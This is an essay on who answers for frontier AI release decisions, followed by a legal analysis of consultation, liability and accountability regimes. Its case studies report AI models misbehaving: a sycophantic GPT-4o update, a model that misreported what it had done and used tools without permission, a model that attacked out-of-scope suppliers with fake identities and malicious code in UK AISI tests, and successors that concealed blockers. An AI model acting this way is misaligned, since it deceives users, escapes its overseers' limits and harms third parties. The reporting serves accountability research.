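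The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (Seetharaman, 2024) reported that safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch. They reportedly worked 20 hours a day and couldn't double-check their results, which were based on incomplete data and suggested that the model was safe enough to release. After the launch, a further analysis reportedly found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs and get them to do dangerous or illegal things.

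The testers got favourable results but did not think well of the testing. A chief executive could truthfully say that no test had given a reason to stop, but that excuse is weak if the same person set the deadline.

According to OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, outside red teamers worked from early March to late June, so some of their testing came after the launch. METR and Apollo Research also did their evaluations after OpenAI had released the text version. OpenAI was still holding back the new voice features, so the late testing could at least influence those. OpenAI published the card in August, almost three months after the launch.

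Under OpenAI's rules at the time, the decision belonged to the chief executive or someone he designated. The parents of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT alleged in a 2025 lawsuit against Sam Altman that he had personally brought the launch forward and overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, this would show that he made the decision himself.

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held answered publicly for the launch. She said the company "didn't cut corners" and acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. When five senators wrote to Altman that July about the company's safety practices, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon replied with assurances about rigorous safety protocols.

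The launch somewhat reduced OpenAI staff's trust in the company, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other disputes. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned two days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", without mentioning GPT-4o. In September 2024 OpenAI made its board's Safety and Security Committee more independent. But in April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies. GPT-4o had reportedly done worse in that category than the first tests suggested.

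### The update that flattered its users

Ten days after that change to the framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT far too eager to tell people what they wanted to hear, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. In one widely shared exchange, it praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also encouraged users' anger and impulsive actions.

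*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company's own account, reports that its automated evaluations looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers, though, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before a launch, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the positive results. It released the update, and later wrote that this had been "the wrong call".

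Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a somewhat different account in the New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that trial users were more likely to return to the new version daily, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users. Employees told the reporters that the team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but that nobody had explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing of this update.

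Both accounts may be accurate, but the difference affects how much blame the decision-maker deserves, because "it feels off" is a much vaguer warning than "it flatters people".

Altman wrote on X two days after the rollout that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, took questions on Reddit. Both discussed the mistake under their own names, but OpenAI attributes the decision to launch to "we" in its written account.

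OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, and the rollback took about a day. The immediate consequences were embarrassing but otherwise small. The company promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to let some users volunteer to test updates early and to "explicitly approve" a model's behaviour before each launch, but it didn't specify who would give that approval.

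### GPT-6.1 Astra: the model OpenAI didn't release

Almost 17 months later, OpenAI cancelled a launch partly because of deception. GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in October 2026. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model wrote better than its predecessors and could finish more difficult tasks without human help.

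Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it had also become more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model later that day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

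News organisations disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, described a cancelled launch, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a delay. Both are partly right, because OpenAI gave up this version but planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, the underlying network that it trains further to make a product.

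Jain explained the decision, but it isn't clear whether she made it. The decision process in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is mainly for dangers such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but OpenAI cancelled this model for dishonesty and for exceeding its instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether the company used that process or another.

OpenAI had another relevant safeguard by then. It wrote in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use such models internally. Alignment here means how well a model does what people want. A bad result should then stop the model without anyone having to persuade others to stop it, a safeguard the testers of the flattering update lacked. But OpenAI described a barrier to internal use, not public release,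 and it hasn't said whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed.

### Did outsiders play any part?

Press accounts attribute the concerns about Astra 6.1 to OpenAI's researchers, and *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision to scrap it as "seemingly unilateral".

Outside testing may have had an indirect influence, because it had found similar behaviour in the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the institute's tests of that model before OpenAI released it. The institute asked the model to complete a cybersecurity exercise in a fully simulated environment, with the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity switched off. GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. It created fake identities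 to deceive developers, delivered malicious code to open-source projects, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 anyway. It could reasonably have given the results limited weight, since every attack was simulated, the public version has the filters, and the model often seemed to realise it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked targets it had said were real.

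UK AISI published these findings on September 28, the day the cancellation became public. Nothing in the accounts connects the two events. Within a month, OpenAI had released one model despite worrying results from outside tests and cancelled the next after worrying results from internal ones. The models and tests were different, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI listens more to its staff than to outsiders. But if the institute's warning contributed to the cancellation, the institute deserves credit it hasn't received.

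### Could the public see how OpenAI decided?

Most of the experts who responded to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the cancellation. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it great news but said "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". He wanted independent oversight, so that such choices wouldn't depend entirely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with holding the model back but pointed out that no one could tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm.

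Jackson also thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision, but objects to a private company making it. OpenAI has a financial interest in having the best model on the market, and its competitors may be less careful. A reader replied under the article that only the company that made a model can decide not to release it. This is a fair answer about the cancellation, since no regulator would have forced OpenAI to launch. It doesn't work when the company releases a model despite equally bad test results.

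The secrecy matters even when the company is being careful, because outsiders can't learn where the limit lies. According to NPR, Jain said OpenAI had "an extremely high bar". But nobody can compare one model with another without the scores, and a cancelled model may never get a system card.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, on November 17, along with a smaller model called Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This failure resembles one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced it.

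Releasing the later model may have been consistent with cancelling the earlier one. Its omissions may have been rarer or less serious than the earlier model's deceptions, and OpenAI didn't hide the issue, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*) thought the new model still seemed "pretty misaligned". He quotes Altman as saying only that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". There are no published results for the cancelled model, so critics can't compare the two to find out why only the later one met the standard.

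The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI less than it first seemed. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that it came the day before the company's developer conference, where OpenAI could have announced the model. Some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected sceptics to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Customers got a new Astra about two to seven weeks after the cancelled model would have launched in October. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, but apparently announced no new rule about who decides on releases.

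### Seven episodes compared

The table lists these three decisions alongside four episodes from earlier sections. The UK AISI incident happened during a test, so it involved no release decision, but it raises the same question of who answers for harm.

| Episode | Advice or warning | What happened | Was the decision-maker named? | Did that person answer the advice with reasons? | Did consequences reach that person? |
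|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Adverse, private | Microsoft went ahead | No | No | None known at Microsoft |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Favourable results, complaints about time; private until leaked | OpenAI launched on schedule | No | No; a spokeswoman defended the process | None known |
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | Favourable numbers, uneasy testers; private until OpenAI disclosed it | OpenAI launched the update, then withdrew it | No | The company did, afterwards | Embarrassment |
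| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Adverse, about an early version; public at launch | Anthropic changed the model and released it | Not in the system card | The company did, at launch | None known |
| ChatGPT adult mode, 2025–26 | Adverse; private until leaked | OpenAI pressed on, then shelved it | Altman for the plan, nobody for shelving it | No | Bad publicity |
| UK AISI incident, 2026 | Automated warnings about training; private until Anthropic disclosed them | Models acted against real targets during a test | No | Both organisations did, afterwards | None known |
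| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Adverse, from staff; public once OpenAI had followed it | OpenAI cancelled the release | No; Jain explained it | The company did, in outline | None known |

Seven episodes are too few for percentages, and they aren't a fair sample. Five involve OpenAI, and none comes from Google, Meta or xAI. Outsiders know about them because someone leaked a disagreement or the organisation chose to describe what had happened. Leaked episodes are more likely to show managers ignoring good advice, while companies are more likely to describe mistakes they learned from. Consultations that worked without incident are missing. If a tester privately warned Google about a model and Google fixed the problem the same week, the public would probably never hear of it.

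Given those gaps, favourable advice seems to have been useful mainly as a defence. After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI pointed to its extensive testing, and after the flattery update it pointed to the good numbers. This is partial evidence that consultation dilutes responsibility, because in both cases the results helped OpenAI explain the decision without saying who had made it. However, OpenAI admitted that the second decision was wrong and did not blame the testers or the users who had liked the update.

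Companies often did not act on adverse advice at first. Microsoft went ahead in India, and OpenAI went ahead with the flattering update and, for a time, with adult mode. The clearest exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, where the company's own staff gave the warning and based it on poor test results. The testers of the flattering update had only an impression, and OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers. Measured evidence doesn't always change a company's plans, though. OpenAI kept working on adult mode despite the measured error rate of its age checks.

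Publicity seems to have affected whether companies explained their decisions more than what they decided. Anthropic answered the Apollo advice that it published, whereas OpenAI never published a reply to its well-being council's private advice. Although OpenAI chose to disclose its researchers' private concerns in the GPT-6.1 Astra case, it had followed them, and a company has little reason to hide advice that makes it look careful. Rejected warnings are the harder case, and nobody has published one from these seven episodes along with the decision-maker's own reply.

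Consequences for individuals are even rarer. The closest case is Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, and the India test was at most one of several reasons for it.

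## Does consultation protect a lab or its directors in law?

Consultation protects a lab's directors better than it protects the company. If a hospital sues over an attack that used the lab's model, the usual defendant is the company, which pays any damages. The directors face a different kind of lawsuit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf because the board's conduct cost it money. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic as corporations, a director who honestly relied on a competent expert has a statutory defence. The company has no such defence against the hospital, although outside testing may help persuade a jury that it was careful.

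### When can directors rely on experts?

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on advice from its staff, board committees and outside experts. Uebler (2010) wrote that Delaware had offered such protection for more than six decades. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) lists the conditions for relying on an expert. The directors must believe that the advice is within the expert's professional competence, the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care, and the directors must rely on the advice in good faith. They don't have to investigate the expert's report themselves.

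The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, failed to get this protection in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). They had approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. They hadn't read the sale agreement or asked for a valuation study. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent and held that the protection covers "good faith, not blind reliance".

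A lab's board would be in a similar position if the chief executive told it just before a launch that the outside testers were happy, and no director asked what they had tested or for how long. Directors who had read the testers' report and asked about its gaps would be much safer. Trusting a tester gives a chief executive a moral excuse under similar conditions.

However, the statute covers board members, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the people who normally decide on a release act as company officers. A court might let an officer rely on experts too, but section 141(e) doesn't require it to. Even directors may have less protection than the words "fully protected" suggest. Skadden (2014) warned that the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *Rural Metro* that year had exposed a gap in the protection of conscientious directors.

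In *Rural Metro*, the court also held the board's adviser, the investment bank RBC Capital Markets, liable for its part in the board's failures when the company was sold, and the bank had to pay about $76 million. An outside tester could in principle face a similar claim for knowingly misleading a lab's board, but not for an honest mistake.

Directors today need the reliance defence less than Trans Union's directors did. After that case, Delaware let companies free their directors from paying damages for carelessness. But according to the State of Delaware, companies can't excuse disloyalty this way. Delaware courts treat a bad-faith failure to oversee the company as disloyalty.

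### What does a board have to know about safety?

Shareholders who accuse a board of failing to oversee the company bring a *Caremark* claim, named after a 1996 case. They must show either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or that the directors had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* notes that courts have called this possibly the hardest claim to win in corporate law.

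In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food, yet the board had no committee for it and no regular process for discussing it. Managers had received alarming test results that never reached the directors. Blue Bell pointed out that government inspectors had visited its plants, but the court held that complying with food regulations didn't show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

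The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the court found that shareholders had sufficiently alleged both kinds of failure. They alleged that the board had no proper system for overseeing safety before the first 737 MAX crash and ignored red flags between the first crash and the second. The aircraft's federal certification did not protect the directors from the lawsuit, which they settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reports.

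Dangerous capabilities are surely as critical to a frontier lab as food safety was to the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. A board that never arranged to hear about test results could therefore lose on the first ground, and one that heard a serious warning and did nothing could lose on the second. Directors can't protect themselves by not asking, which reduces the temptation to consult only when the news is likely to be good.

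The cases also give boards a reason to keep records. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), the law firm Weil Gotshal advises directors to document their safety oversight in a form they can produce when shareholders demand to see the company's records. A shareholder could then learn how the board answered a tester's objection, even if the public couldn't. It is less clear whether OpenAI's shareholders could see the minutes of its Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit foundation.

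These cases may frighten directors less than one might expect. The Boeing ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue, and insurers paid the settlement, which went to Boeing rather than to the families of the dead. The court also dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson. But that dismissal offers little reassurance to a lab's chief executive, because in 2023 the same court held in a case about McDonald's that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight.

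### What does a written warning do to the company's defence?

In a negligence case, the hospital would have to show that the lab failed to take reasonable care. The lab would probably reply that it had tested the model as thoroughly as its competitors test theirs. That evidence would help, but a court could still find the lab negligent, because a whole industry can be careless.

The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). A storm sank coal barges that two tugs were towing up the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, since a radio cost little compared with what it could save. He wrote that courts must in the end decide what care is required.

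Falling short of industry custom therefore hurts a lab in court more than meeting it helps. If every lab gives outside testers a week, a jury may still decide that a week was too little. But a jury will want to know why a lab used no outside testers when every other lab did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the same case to argue that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, already carry some legal force, because courts can use them to work out what was reasonable.

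A tester's report also affects what the lab could have foreseen. If a tester had warned the lab in writing about the trick a criminal later used against the hospital, the lab could hardly argue that nobody could have expected it. The lab would also find it harder to blame only the criminal, because someone else's crime is a weaker defence when it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness.

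The warning could also increase the damages. In California, a victim who wants punitive damages from a company generally has to show an officer, director or managing agent consciously disregarded the danger, or approved of others doing so. A warning that reached the chief executive is much better evidence of this than one that stayed with a junior researcher. The company's lawyers might therefore prefer the chief executive not to read it, but the directors have a strong reason under *Marchand* to make sure somebody senior does.

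Lawyers sometimes commission sensitive reports in the hope of keeping them confidential, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though the bank's law firm had arranged the work.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about keeping records. They cite research on nuclear security, based partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good documentation can greatly reduce a company's exposure to liability. This is plausible for a lab that acts on what it learns. Anthropic's account of how it fixed the problem Apollo found in Claude Opus 4, for example, would probably help the company in court. But records can also help the other side if they contain a precise warning and no response to it.

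### Does a government test work like government approval?

Official approval of a product can sometimes block lawsuits over it. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation. The FDA had approved the catheter after its most rigorous kind of review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. Congress had barred states from setting medical device safety requirements that differed from federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a successful negligence claim would amount to such a requirement, so Riegel's case failed.

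A year later, *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result. Diana Levine lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. Wyeth argued that it was protected because the FDA had approved the drug and its label. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that the manufacturer remained responsible for its label at all times. Congress hadn't barred lawsuits like hers over prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

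Voluntary model testing is much closer to *Wyeth*. No federal law blocks the hospital's claim on the grounds that a government institute tested the model, and the lab remains free to improve its safeguards or delay the release. The lab's position is weaker than Wyeth's because Wyeth had government approval, and a government test of a model isn't an approval.

Even a legally required review by a government agency may not protect a company from lawsuits. In an earlier case, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had let onto the market because it was similar to older devices. That kind of review took about 20 hours on average and wasn't mainly about safety.

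People who want a government veto over releases should therefore consider how it would affect lawsuits. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei proposed that regulators should be able to block frontier models, as the FAA can ground aircraft. If Congress also copied the rule for medical devices, one approval could leave the hospital with nobody to sue. But Congress wouldn't have to copy that rule. Boeing had federal certification for the 737 MAX and still accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in the Ethiopian crash.

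### Which laws require an outside evaluation?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, doesn't require an independent audit, though an earlier version of the bill would have required one every year, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none were.

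The company remains responsible under California's SB 53, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as leaving companies to design their own safety practices while giving government ways to check their claims.

An early dispute shows how much depends on the wording of a company's own safety framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that the model couldn't. OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It was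 therefore defending itself partly by citing its own staff's advice about a rule it had written.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law. Both require developers to describe their use of outside assessors but not to hire any. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Its fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

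Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports. According to the Assembly committee's summary of the bill, the auditor must explain any significant departure from the law and assess whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety duties. The audit should help outsiders find out who is in charge of safety at a lab, but the lead auditor has to sign the report, not the person who decided on a release.

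The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring consultation before a release. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories must use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They must also assign responsibility for these risks within the company.

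A signatory to the code has to send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies going ahead with a model. The report must describe how the company made the decision and whether outside evaluators' findings influenced it. Of these four sets of rules, the code does best on the test about reasons. But the public normally won't see the full report, and the company pays any fine under the AI Act.

### Should certified models get legal protection?

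Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as first proposed in early 2025, would let California's AI developers use certification of a model as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Private organisations chosen by the state's attorney general would certify the models. The defence, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield", would exclude only intentional misconduct.

Supporters argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for giving companies predictable rules without heavy regulation. Another argument for some protection is fairness. A written warning can hurt a lab in court, so a lab that invites testers takes a legal risk that a competitor avoids by not inviting them.

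The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards, and that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier. It also gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. Under the bill, if one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer.

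The committee's best argument was that if only intentional harm leads to liability, a company is safer when it doesn't look for dangers, because nobody can then show that it meant to cause them. The shield would have encouraged companies to consult once, for the certification, and discouraged them from consulting again. The quality of the tests is a further problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

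In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Later versions dropped the presumption too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final law on September 9, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a developer has had an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

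The Consumer Attorneys of California wanted roughly this when they opposed the original bill. They argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. A lab can show the jury its audit, and the hospital can argue that the audit missed the flaw or that the lab ignored it.

California has until January 2028 to write its criteria for the new "independent verification organizations", and labs don't have to use these organisations. The organisations may charge the labs they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. An assessor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Even evaluators who refuse fees can need a lab's resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 worth of tokens METR used in its inquiry into the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

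US senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for developers when people misuse advanced models or AI agents go rogue, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a draft House bill would make it easier to sue developers for damages.

### Do current lawsuits cite ignored advice?

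Many lawsuits against OpenAI cite warnings the company received, most of them from its own staff rather than from outside advisers. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the accusation that Sam Altman overruled his safety team to speed up the launch.

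On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named Altman as a defendant. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses the company and Altman of ignoring internal and external safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The ten counts include negligence and product liability (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (University of Auckland, 2026) summarises the state's claim that OpenAI's documents warned from 2023 that the model could coach people in committing crimes. If the state can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that such harm was unforeseeable.

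Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly alleging that it falsely presented its products as safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states cite whistleblowers and internal watchdogs, and they argue that some of OpenAI's publicised safety measures, such as a pledge to spend more computing power on safety research, were part of a façade. California's attorney general sued in November, also alleging deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

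These deception claims create a risk for any lab that advertises its consultations. If the lab tells customers that outside experts tested a model but not that they objected, a court might find the statement misleading even if every word is true. This is a reason to publish the objections too, although a cautious lawyer might advise publishing nothing.

Four advocacy groups have brought a broader case. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI to argue that the companies know their models are unsafe. These quotations are weak evidence about any particular release. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", unlike a tester's report, doesn't identify a flaw that Anthropic could have fixed.

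So far these are all allegations. But Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another state suit against Altman personally, and in such suits it matters who made the decision. An executive isn't normally liable for a company's wrongs just because he runs it, but he can be liable for those he took part in. The plaintiffs therefore need to establish whether Altman himself set the deadline for GPT-4o's safety tests. If their cases get far enough, they can demand OpenAI's internal messages and question its executives under oath.

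## Which arrangements keep responsibility with a named decision-maker?

A lab could record who approved a release on the day of the approval, whereas a court may need years to find out. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for any lab that says somebody is in control. The lab should give a name, a date and a number that others can check, and either point to a stop it has used or tested or admit that it has not done either. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea, but it is still a good way to tell a working rule from one that exists only on paper.

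### Should one person sign each release?

The simplest rule is that one person signs off on the release. The signer should approve a specific version of the model, confirm that they have read the adverse advice, and accept the remaining risk. This meets the test about naming the decision-maker, but it adds consequences for the signer only if a law, a contract or a board attaches them to the signature.

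A lab can formally satisfy the rule by describing the signer vaguely. Microsoft's safety framework leaves the final decision to "Executive Officers (or their delegates)", and Stelling and colleagues still gave it 75% for defining who owns each risk. A lab could also require the signature of a safety officer who has no power to delay the launch. That would be worse than no signature, because the officer would take the blame for someone else's decision.

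The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and the finance chief of American companies to each certify every quarterly and annual report. They confirm that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report risks a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

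Executives who certify a statement only "to their knowledge" can avoid responsibility by saying they didn't know it was false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion, but Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A release statement should therefore list the warnings the signer has read, so that nobody has to prove later that the signer knew of them.

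Research on the first certifications, which regulators ordered from large companies in the summer of 2002, is mixed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that share prices behaved about the same whether or not executives certified on time. Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that bank shares rose slightly when chief executives certified, perhaps because a bank's accounts are hard for outsiders to judge. A frontier lab's tests are at least as hard to judge. But these studies measured investors' reactions, not whether companies reported more honestly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence about auditors, from research in which requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved the results.

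### What happened when Britain tried it with bankers?

After the financial crisis and the rigging of a key interest rate, a British parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Britain's Senior Managers regime followed the commission's report, *Changing Banking for Good* (Hickman, 2022, *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*). Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank has kept a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager, but only if they show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

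One case resembles a bad AI release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. The regulator found that the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, hadn't made sure that TSB properly checked whether its main supplier was ready to run the system. It fined him £81,620 in April 2023. So the regime can penalise an executive who trusts others' assurances too easily, though in this case it took five years.

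The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the regime in 2020. It found that senior people took more responsibility for their actions and were easier for firms and the authority to hold to account, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95% of the firms the authority surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. But Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the survey covered only 120 firms, fewer than 10% of the 1,500 or so under the regime. These firms were also describing their own behaviour to their regulator, which may have biased their answers.

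The evaluation offers less support for the idea that the regime works through punishment. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) notes that the authority sees the regime mainly as a tool for supervision and acknowledges that cases take a long time. A supervisor who knows whom to contact can get a problem fixed without fining anyone, but AI labs would get this benefit only if somebody supervised them. The authority also believed that individual and board responsibility could complement each other, but according to Bvalco's *Note on collective and individual accountability*, it planned to seek further views on whether they do.

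Ten years on, Britain is trimming the regime but keeping it. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) set out the government's final reforms in April. The government and regulators want to halve the burden while preserving individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists the first changes, including those to the rules on statements of responsibilities and management responsibilities maps. A lab could keep its own version much shorter, since it makes few major releases and needs only one name for each.

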